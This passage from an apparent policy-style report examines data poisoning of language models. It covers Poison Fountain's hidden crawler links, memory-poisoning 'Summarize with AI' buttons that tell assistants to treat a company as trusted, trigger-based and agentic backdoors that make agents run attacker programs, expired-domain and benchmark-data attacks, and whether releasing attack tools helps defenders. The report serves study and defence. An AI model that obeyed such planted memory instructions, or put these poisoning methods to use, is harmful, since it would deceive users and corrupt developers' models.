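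A participating website owner adds links that people don't see but crawlers may follow. The links lead either to the fountain's own site or to the owner's server, which fetches a fresh sample from the fountain and passes it on. If enough owners use their own servers, the poison will appear to come from many unrelated websites, so developers won't be able to avoid it by blocking one address.

Website owners control the whole page, so they can also insert poisoned data more easily than the commenters in the attacks that Graf and colleagues simulated, where most pages had no comment section. And because the organisers would be happy to damage any language model, they don't have to get their poison into a particular one.

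Website owners who pass the samples on take a risk, because their servers republish whatever anonymous strangers send them. A commenter made this point after a user named atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Another commenter shared one of the service's samples, a program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. The program makes the Earth's radius about 1,000 kilometres too long and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. It is neatly laid out and has plenty of explanatory notes, so a reader in a hurry could miss both errors.

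### What Poison Fountain takes from the 250-document study

According to Red Hot Cyber, the idea for the project came largely from research that Anthropic published in October 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers put a backdoor into language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. UK AISI reports that about 250 documents were enough for every size of model. The number didn't rise with the amount of clean training data, though many people would have expected it to.

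This result is encouraging for saboteurs, but it is weak evidence that Poison Fountain works. The 250 documents all taught the model the same thing, and they had almost nothing to compete with because an unusual trigger hardly appears in clean data. Poison Fountain's samples have no trigger. According to a commenter in atomic128's thread, another language model writes them, so their errors vary, and each error has to compete with all the correct code on the same subject. A second commenter asked how poison that keeps changing could achieve any specific, measurable effect. The Nightshade results support this doubt, because in that case the amount of poison needed rose with the amount of clean data on the same subject.

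The goals are different too. Poison Fountain's organisers are attempting availability poisoning, and the 250-document study tested only a backdoor.

### Who uses it

The project's Reddit community hopes to feed crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, but the signs of actual use are more modest. By mid-June, Zhang and colleagues had counted 306 posts in that community. Across all 25 communities, posts about taking action against AI mentioned Poison Fountain 64 times, compared with 465 times for Nightshade and 446 for Glaze. Poison Fountain was only five months old, so its monthly rate of mentions was close to Nightshade's, although some of the posts were probably in its own community.

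Data poisoning is still a minor interest among people who dislike AI. Of the 3,312 posts about action, 151 (4.6%) involved it. That figure leaves out most posts about Nightshade, because the researchers counted them as image protection. Even in anti-AI communities, 46.1% of the threads announcing a tool's release included some scepticism.

Other people have made the service easier to use. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for a popular type of online forum, adds hidden links to every page that a visitor sees without logging in. By default, it also tells crawlers to stay away from the poisoned pages, so it mainly affects crawlers that ignore such instructions.

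### Whether filters stop the poison

Zhang and colleagues also ran the fountain's output through the software that developers use to clean training data. Human checkers first found defects in 66.5% of the code samples they read, including made-up facts, broken logic and misused commands. The team then applied the filters behind StarCoder2, an open language model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of the samples, close to the 95.0% they kept of ordinary code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

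The filters kept the poison because they assess code mainly by its format. They can remove files that are garbled, duplicated or oddly structured, but they don't check whether a program is correct. The researchers found the same weakness with tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. At first only 16.4% of the tarpit text got through the filters for ordinary writing, but 91.9% did after a trivial change in punctuation. Graf and colleagues also note that the filters for pretraining data assess whole documents and aren't designed to detect deliberately planted text.

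So public filters don't defeat Poison Fountain, but it isn't known whether the big companies' private filters do. Commenters on Hacker News said that the leading laboratories have large data-quality teams that train small models to predict whether a batch of data will improve the main model. Others suggested having a language model read each sample and judge whether it makes sense. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that such cleaning makes commercial systems much harder to poison. This seems likely, but neither the commenters nor TechRadar offers a test of it.

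The organisers may also be making their poison easier to filter out. They promise an almost endless supply of it, which a company could use to train a detector, much as LightShed was trained on images poisoned by Nightshade. It isn't clear how well this would work, because wrong code may have no telltale pattern, and a detector would need the Earth's true radius to recognise a false one.

Some of the output has reached the archives that developers train on. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. These included material from tarpits and a poisoning service. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a cleaned collection for training language models. The real totals are probably higher, since the team could search only for addresses it knew about. But 564 documents is very little in an archive of billions of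 pages. Comparing them with the 250 documents in Anthropic's study would be misleading, because these don't share a trigger or teach a single behaviour.

Nobody has shown that the fountain makes a model worse. The checkers found no defect in about a third of its code samples, so a crawler that collects them also collects some usable code. Researchers could test the effect by training two copies of a small model, one with the fountain's output mixed into its data, and comparing how well they program. Repeating the test with different amounts of poison could show how much of the web the organisers would have to fill before anyone noticed.

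A prank by a different Reddit group in June 2026 had a more visible effect. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries repeated it as fact for a while. The system appears to have been reading fresh web pages to answer questions, as in retrieval-augmented generation, rather than using a model trained on the story. Tricking a system that reads the live web is quicker than poisoning a model, and the pranksters can see immediately whether it has worked.

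### Memory poisoning as marketing

Marketers have found another way to influence AI, by adding to the memory of assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot rather than changing the model. These assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and past projects and use them in later conversations. A company puts a button on its website, usually labelled "Summarize with AI", that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. Most major assistants allow links to do this. The request asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may treat the note as the reader's own wish and favour the company when the reader asks for advice weeks later.

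This resembles data poisoning in that someone plants false or biased material where an AI system will rely on it, the victim doesn't notice, and the effect lasts. But no model trains on the note planted in an assistant's memory, so it affects only one person's assistant, while a poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it. The marketer therefore needs a click from each person they want to influence. People can also look through their assistant's memory and delete the note, although few are likely to think of it.

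Marketers avoid most of the technical difficulties of poisoning a model. Their poison is a note of a sentence or two in plain language, which takes no computing to make, and a reader delivers it to the assistant by clicking a button. The marketer can press the same button in a private account and see straight away whether the assistant saved the note.

Microsoft (2026) searched for such links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies were all legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial services, where biased advice could do serious harm. The most aggressive prompts put whole advertisements, including product features, into the assistant's memory.

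Microsoft's researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools. CiteMET is a free package of code that adds the buttons to a website. The Decoder describes a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which produces the links with one click. The makers of both advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting websites to rank higher in search results. Plugins also let website owners add the buttons without handling code.

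Microsoft says these tools explain why the practice spread so quickly. They probably helped, since few marketing departments would have come up with the idea on their own. But the company doesn't say how many of the 31 businesses used CiteMET or anything like it, and it gives no figures from before the tools came out. Anyone who has seen one of these links can copy it without special software, so the tools may have done more to publicize the trick than to make it easier.

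It is also unclear how often the trick works. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. Its researchers say only that success varied between assistants and changed over time, as companies altered how memory works and added protections. In several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in Copilot. Microsoft makes Copilot and sells security software, so it has reasons both to present its own product as well defended and to take the threat seriously. Independent testers could settle the question fairly easily by pressing the same buttons in each major assistant every month and checking what it had saved.

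The count of 50 prompts is probably too low, because the search covered links in emails and most of these buttons are on web pages. Some of what it missed may look like normal advertising. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that influencing AI answers "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's point of view. He has a point about the content he was discussing, which is posted for AI systems to find. The hidden instruction in a summary button is harder to defend as advertising, because the reader asked only for a summary.

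Other people could exploit the planted notes too. Many of the websites in Microsoft's study have comment sections or forums. Microsoft warns that if an assistant has learned to treat a whole site as authoritative, it may give extra weight to what strangers post there. A company that promotes itself with CiteMET could then help someone else mislead its customers.

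## How much do these tools help a real attacker?

Research toolkits help attackers most with designing and computing the poison, but both steps have become easy even without a toolkit, at least for language models. How much a toolkit helps therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker already has a way to add poisoned data to a developer's training set.

### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage, in what was then the largest set of pretraining poisoning experiments. The study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute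 and the Alan Turing Institute, helped inspire Poison Fountain.

The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

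To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A likely reason larger models didn't need more poisoned documents is that they learn more from each example, which offsets the documents' smaller share of the training data.

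In smaller experiments with other behaviours, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

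Although these results make poisoning look easier, a toolkit would still save an attacker very little work, because anyone who can write a short program can produce 250 documents of gibberish. The harm is also limited, since a saboteur could put the trigger on a web page to stop a model from reading the page properly but couldn't use this backdoor to steal anything.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

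Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later by researchers from Anthropic and several universities, tested whether a much more dangerous backdoor would survive. This backdoor made an AI agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker on the user's computer.

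They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This later training used first example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then practice tasks that a program could grade.

The best attack worked on 92.7% of the test requests to the largest model, 51.9% to the middle model and 13.1% to the smallest. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once, so the chance on a single try is lower. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

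Expert design made a large difference to this attack. The 92.7% result came from a trigger that can turn up naturally in the victim's own work. With a rare trigger, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, the rate was 10.5%. With an older way of writing the poison instead of the new one, the rate was only 3.2%, even with the natural trigger. A tool that packaged the better design could therefore save an ambitious attacker real work.

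The attack also took far more poison than the gibberish one, because 0.1% of the data in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. The researchers tested each smaller amount only once, and only with the rare trigger. Its success rate fell from 20% with the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. A run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, which the team puts down to chance. Nobody has reported how the natural trigger, which matters more for real attacks, performs with so little poison. Until someone does, the 250-document figure is best treated as applying only to one simple backdoor.

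None of these experiments used models with more than 13 billion parameters, so it is also unclear what happens in the largest commercial models. The agent backdoor became more effective as the models grew. In Graf and colleagues' experiments on opinions, however, fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models than from small ones. This may be because a backdoor stays inactive during later training, so nothing corrects it, while a general leaning affects ordinary answers, so training can correct it. Neither team tested this explanation.

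### Why data access may be the real limit

In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting poisoned documents into the training data, not producing enough of them. Someone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page was included could simply make the page longer. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger because it was defending its decision to publish, but the evidence on data access mostly supports its argument.

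Graf and colleagues' survival rates allow a rough estimate of the work each attack would take through comment sections. About 4% of the comments an attacker posted would reach the training data, and most pages have no comment section.

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents needed | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Agent runs a malicious program (rare trigger, 1.4% success) | 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
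| Agent runs a malicious program (natural trigger, 92.7% success) | 500,000 | 380 million | 13 million |

A single spammer with automated software could carry out the attack in the first row. The attack in the last row would take an enormous campaign, which website owners would have many chances to notice. Even the first row may be too favourable to the attacker. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have less effect than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues also detected comment sections from the code of each page, which doesn't reveal every defence against bots. When they had a language model rewrite the text before training, as some developers do, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison.

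Buying expired domains was once a much cheaper way to poison training data, at $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in their ten datasets to find the expired ones, then checked which of those a registrar was selling and for how much. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even with a new one, COYO-700M, the same budget could have bought control of 0.1% of the images on its release day.

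An attack like this affects only people who download the images after the domains change hands. To find out whether anyone still downloaded them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They counted a download only when requests from one internet address covered at least 90% of the images the team controlled in that dataset. Over six months they found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They sent back error messages instead of images, so they harmed nobody.

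The researchers then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model mislabelled their chosen picture 60% of the time. The price and method date from 2022 and 2023, but the study shows that gaining access to the data depended little on machine-learning skill and required only domain searches, some money and a simple web server.

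Many people already have those skills. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 expired domains being re-registered each day in the first half of 2026. One group connected with malware scams controls more than 10,000 domains. These buyers want the old sites' visitors and reputation, and Infoblox's figures are not evidence that they are poisoning data. But a group like this would need little new expertise to try data poisoning.

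Six of the ten datasets have since adopted integrity checks that use hashes, short codes calculated from each image's contents. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind LAION-400M and its larger successor, says it computed hashes for the successor in March 2023 because of the study. The hashes later helped it remove links to suspected child abuse images. LAION now asks people who want the revised dataset to state their affiliation and accept conditions. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded.

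This protection works only if people use it, and it also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Anyone who rejected the mismatches would lose most of the collection. Three datasets that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first released their study, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still came without hashes.

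The same study found that attackers could also exploit the copies Wikipedia regularly publishes of all its articles. If Wikipedia makes a copy just before an editor removes vandalism, the false text stays in that copy permanently. The team estimated that attackers could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English copy if Wikipedia did nothing to limit or ban them. In practice, Wikipedia would act against them, so the real figure is probably lower.

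Poor access also makes it harder for attackers to learn from failure. If a planted backdoor doesn't work in the finished model, they can't tell whether the crawler missed their pages, a filter removed them, or later training weakened the effect, and a toolkit can't help them find out.

### Giving developers a reason to use the poison

An attacker who can't secretly add poisoned data to a developer's training set can try to get the developer to choose that data. Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests called benchmarks, and they look for training data that will raise those scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, designed an attack that exploits this. In its simplest version, the attacker publishes a training dataset that improves a model's score on a benchmark but also plants a backdoor. In other versions, the attacker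 creates or alters the benchmark itself. Some of these depend on developers training on the test questions or on AI-written variations of them, a form of cheating that some developers have been accused of.

The team tried five versions of the attack on three tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples, depending on the task. Scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. In the simplest version, where the benchmark was clean, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points. The planted behaviours were fairly mild, such as choosing a particular answer or refusing a harmless request.

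Two standard filters caught almost none of the poisoned examples. These filters flag text that a model predicts poorly, but the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. The researchers suggest that searching for unusually predictable examples might work better. The attack was much weaker in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its success rate there never went above 30%.

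Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they didn't test whether any developer would adopt the data. The improvement in scores is also less persuasive than it looks, because they compared each poisoned model with one that hadn't trained on data for that benchmark. Clean data for the same task would presumably have raised the score as well. A developer with a choice of datasets would need a reason to pick the poisoned one, such as a lower price or a supplier they trust.

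Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Trained to betray*, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that developers get from other people can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The danger resembles that of the agent backdoor in pretraining, but the attack happens later, when a developer adapts an existing model. An attacker who can persuade someone to install a finished model doesn't need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units in a network. Advanced AI agents could detect the unusual edits.

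Toolkits are probably most useful to attackers who supply datasets. These attackers control every example, can guess which open models people will fine-tune, and can rehearse the attack on their own copies. *PoisonForge* and *AutoBackdoor* automate much of this work. Neither provides the good reputation, or the convincing impersonation of someone who has one, that the attacker needs to get someone to choose the dataset over the many others on Hugging Face.

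### Poisoning outside the laboratory

All these success rates come from experiments in which researchers poisoned the training data themselves. There is much less evidence about real attacks. To look for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. In a dataset of about 3 million captioned pictures, they found one such domain by comparing how the images looked. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. They also examined a few thousand domains from LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. They searched only two datasets for one kind of attack, and their last copy of LAION-400M dated from August 2022, so their results are not evidence about what has happened since.

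The attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, which had clearer effects, took persistence more than technical skill. The same may be true of propaganda. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* discusses reports that Russian networks are flooding the web with false news to corrupt chatbots, and lists 306 domains connected with the campaign. Running hundreds of websites takes money and staff, but not poisoning software. As with the rabies hoax, a chatbot that repeats such a story may simply have found it in a live search.

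Investigators have traced some real activity to ready-made tools. Microsoft connected the planted notes in assistants' memories to CiteMET and a similar program, and Zhang and colleagues found output from a poisoning service in Common Crawl. Neither finding shows that the activity changed a model. No published evidence links any of these cases to a research toolkit such as IBM's.

That is only weak evidence that criminals don't use research toolkits, because an investigator would have trouble telling if they did. Poisoned text carries no mark of the program that produced it, and a developer who discovers a backdoor may never find the documents responsible. Images may be easier to trace, since LightShed learned to recognise the perturbations of several protection tools, and a similar detector might recognise images from a particular toolkit.

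### How to measure uplift

*PoisonForge* and *AutoBackdoor* report success rates for attacks that their own researchers ran, so those rates don't measure how much the tools would help a real attacker. Measuring that would take a controlled trial with novices.

Biology offers a model for such a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool may already be more skilled or determined than those who don't. Because the participants had to do the work rather than describe it, the trial could detect practical difficulties that a written test would miss.

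In a poisoning trial, the organisers would hide how the victim model was trained, so that participants knew no more than an outsider would. To test whether participants could get poisoned data into a training set, the organisers could let them plant whatever they liked in a simulated section of the web, then run it through real crawling and filtering software. The most useful comparison would be between people with a toolkit and people with only an ordinary coding agent, which a real attacker in 2026 would have anyway.

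The organisers should score design, computing, access and checking separately, because few people may succeed at all four. Suppose 153 people split almost evenly into two groups, and a tool doubles the chance of complete success from 5% to 10%. About four people would succeed without the tool and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For the same reason, a result like Hong and colleagues' doesn't prove that the uplift is zero. Large effects on a single part are much easier to detect. If a toolkit raised the share of people who could design working poison from 10% to 90%, a dozen people in each group would be enough.

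## Does publishing an attack tool help defenders more than attackers?

Attack tools can give attackers uplift, but developers and researchers can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses. The balance can differ between publishing a finding, such as how much poison an attack needs, and releasing software that carries out the attack. The case for publishing findings about poisoning is fairly strong, but the case for releasing software is weaker, mainly because the software can attract many more attackers while many of the developers at risk can't apply a fix.

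### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to a repair. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research works the same way. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile.

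How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have learned the attack anyway and whether they can use it. People skilled enough to invent an attack gain little from reading about it, and people who can't apply it gain nothing. Those in between, in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. A paper helps people who can turn a description into a working program. Publishing code extends that help to less skilled people, and an easy-to-use tool extends it further.

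Publishing the simplest attacks on language models enables almost no one who couldn't already carry them out. Anyone able to plant 250 pages of gibberish could also have produced them, so learning that 250 are enough encourages attackers more than it enables them. Publishing the backdoor that makes an AI agent run a malicious program enables more people, because that attack worked well only with an expert design that few attackers would have thought of. A paper makes the design usable by good programmers, and finished software would make it usable by many more people.

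Coding agents narrow the difference between publishing a paper and publishing its code. If an agent can build a working tool from the paper, withholding the code protects people less than it did in 2020, and publishing the paper carries more of the risk that used to come with the code.

Under the framework, the benefit to defenders also depends on whether they would have known anyway, whether a good fix exists, what it costs and how far it will spread. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Publishing flaws in locks helps them less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing helps defenders least in nuclear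 engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

Poisoning is somewhere between the software flaw and the locks. Integrity checks are an easy fix for the expired-domain attack, but they protect only the people who use them. Backdoors inside finished models are more like the locks, because nobody can yet be certain of removing one, and the maker of an open model can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

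Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This applies less to poisoning, because the target is usually a technical system that its owner can change. They also note that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are the most likely to discover an attack for themselves. This point does apply to poisoning, so small developers learn the most from publication, but they are also the least able to act on it.

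### A break-even calculation

Whether releasing an attack tool reduces harm depends heavily on how widely developers adopt the resulting fix, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten attackers each try to poison one model a year and half of them succeed, for 5 successes. If someone then releases a tool and forty people try, harm falls only if fewer than 5 of them succeed, which is a success rate below 12.5%. Suppose the release also leads to a fix that cuts the success rate to 10% against any developer who adopts it.

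| Situation | Attackers | Average success rate | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| After release, no fix | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| After release, everyone adopts the fix | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| After release, half adopt the fix | 40 | 30% | 12 |

In the last row, 2 of the 20 attackers whose targets have the fix succeed, as do 10 of the 20 whose targets lack it. This assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. If they can tell who lacks the fix and attack only those targets, 20 of the 40 succeed, the same as if nobody had adopted it. Even with random targets, adoption has to exceed about 94% before the release does any good.

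The delay before a fix arrives matters too. If the fix takes a year, attackers succeed 20 times that year instead of 5. Even if everyone then adopts the fix, it prevents only one success a year compared with before the tool's release, so it would take 15 years to make up for the 15 extra successes.

If the researchers publish only the finding, and this leads to the same fix but attracts two new attackers instead of thirty, harm falls once about 21% of developers adopt the fix. On these numbers, publishing only the finding is clearly better. But people who favour releasing software would dispute the assumption that defenders could have built the same fix without the software.

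### The case for releasing working attacks

The best reason to release attack software is that defenders need realistic attacks to test against. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examined defences that removed unusual-looking training examples, as many did at the time. The researchers wrote the rules of these defences into the attacker's optimisation problem as constraints, then searched for the most damaging poison that would still pass the check. Their attacks succeeded against common defences of this type, which a developer who had tested them only on basic attacks might have thought safe. The researchers also warned that regularisation, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, can make the model more vulnerable.

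The strongest objection is that defenders can practise on strong attacks without those attacks being public. The TrojAI programme tested detectors on poisoned models that it kept secret. Published defences can also help attackers, since the 2018 attacks worked by using the defences' own rules. Shevlane and Dafoe describe something similar with Grover, a program that writes fake news. When its makers discarded the articles that a detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect. This is a good argument against publishing the newest attacks, but it is less convincing for older ones, because a small developer is unlikely to get into a closed programme and needs something to test with.

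Another argument for release is that other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. Success rates for poisoning depend heavily on details such as the fine-tuning method, so someone who reads only the highest figure will overestimate the danger. Rerunning the experiment is the surest way to find out how large the danger is.

But competent teams can reproduce a result from a good description, without a public download. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data from the 250-document study, yet the paper describes the procedure well enough for another team to repeat it. The cost of training 72 models is probably a bigger obstacle than the missing code. Withholding the code can't have hindered attackers much either, since Anthropic's announcement explains how the team made the poisoned documents.

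Researchers also argue that someone else would find the attack anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing a method does less harm if attackers would discover it on their own. But they reject the excuse that other researchers would soon publish it, because every team could say the same. They ask researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to do. They also warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers, since a government's hackers may be able to reinvent a method that most criminals couldn't.

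They would also exclude a related excuse, that a paper adds little to what is already in print. Souly and colleagues rely partly on this when they say that their attacks already existed in the literature. It is a fair defence of one paper, since attackers could read the earlier work, but small steps add up. In the same ethics statement, they also reassure readers that they had shown no attack that survives realistic later training. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed one that does. It therefore makes sense to judge a line of research as a whole as well as paper by paper.

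The last argument is that secrecy creates false confidence. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains why security specialists distrust systems protected mainly by keeping their workings secret. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy, because the owners feel safer than they are and fewer people look for flaws.

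Their case study is anonymisation. Companies such as AOL and Netflix published data about their users, believing that nobody could identify the individuals. Researchers then identified some of them, which Hall and colleagues say made organisations take the risk seriously. The 250-document study challenged a similar belief, that the size of a training set protects a model.

These examples support publishing findings, but they don't show that anyone needs to release attack software. Kerckhoffs was writing about the defender's secrets, and his principle implies that developers shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing how their filters work. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) says the same about poisoning defences and treats attackers' ignorance as an additional protection at most. Neither source implies that researchers should release programs that beat the filters, and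 a convincing paper can correct a false belief without them.

Hall and colleagues don't ask for full disclosure either. They say security researchers generally prefer to disclose flaws in stages, but they warn against copying that process unchanged for AI, where it can be unclear who has a stake in a flaw. They also point out that AI developers, unlike people working in computer security, train and judge their systems by numerical scores, and publishing a score can make it easier to game. A developer who revealed exactly how it rates training data would show poisoners what to aim for. Hall and colleagues say little about misuse, and their comparison with the long debate over encrypted messaging and other privacy tools is a poor match for software whose purpose is to attack.

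### Does the defender's second move help?

When Anthropic announced the 250-document study, it admitted that the results might encourage attackers. It published them anyway, partly because it considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". Attackers have to choose their poisoned samples first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Publicizing the danger should therefore help developers more than attackers, because developers still have time to respond.

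*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) had already described this asymmetry in a case where many readers will sympathise with the poisoner. People alter the photos they post online so that facial recognition companies can't learn their faces. Once a company has copied a photo, the owner can't change the alteration, but the company can keep the photo until someone invents a better training method. The alteration therefore has to defeat every future method for as long as the person's face stays much the same. Or the company can collect altered pictures now and train on them, much as LightShed's developers did with Nightshade. In attacks on finished models, the developer is the one who has to commit to a defence, which the attacker can then study and adapt to.

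Defenders can take advantage of the order of moves only if they have something to inspect and a method that finds the poison. Cinà and colleagues say a defender's options depend on four things: access to the training data, a separate set of clean data, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. A large laboratory that trains its own models can have all four. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has the parameters and its own examples, but it usually can't see the original developer's training data. If the company rents a model through an online service, it may have none of the four.

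A company can't filter training data it doesn't control. Other defences work on a finished model, but according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* they need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean examples. A company without these depends on its supplier to inspect the model. The company itself gains no advantage from moving second, and publishing the attack warns it of a danger it can do little about except choose its supplier carefully.

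Inspection can also fail when the developer does have the data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that none of the tested data-level defences could reliably stop, even when the defender knew how it worked. Audits of the finished model detected it only some of the time. The researchers also published their code, which others can now use to develop better audits. Until those exist, knowing about the attack doesn't give a developer a dependable way to filter it out.

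Time helps developers of language models less than it helps facial recognition companies. A facial recognition company can go on using old photos, but a chatbot's developer needs recent text and code. People who posted poisoned data last year can't change the copies that crawlers have already collected, but they can study the defences published since then and post something different this year. A developer who learns of an attack only after months of pretraining may be unable to afford to start again.

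Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for large developers, such as Anthropic itself, facing poison that leaves detectable traces. It also concerns publishing a finding rather than releasing a tool. Anthropic's other reason, that attackers struggle to access training data, would be a weaker justification for releasing a tool that designs poison for fine-tuning sets, because people who supply those datasets already have that access.

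Even if developers can respond to the study, it is hard to tell how many have strengthened their defences because of it, since a company that improves its filters has good reason not to describe them. News of the study did spread. Nolan (2025) covered it in *Fortune* the same month, in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI models*, and Anand (2026) was still using it to warn businesses on 4 December 2026, in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. According to the subheading of Anand's article, fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model. This overstates the result, since the main experiment only made models produce gibberish. Such a warning may lead companies to worry about the wrong attack.

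### The saboteurs who read the study

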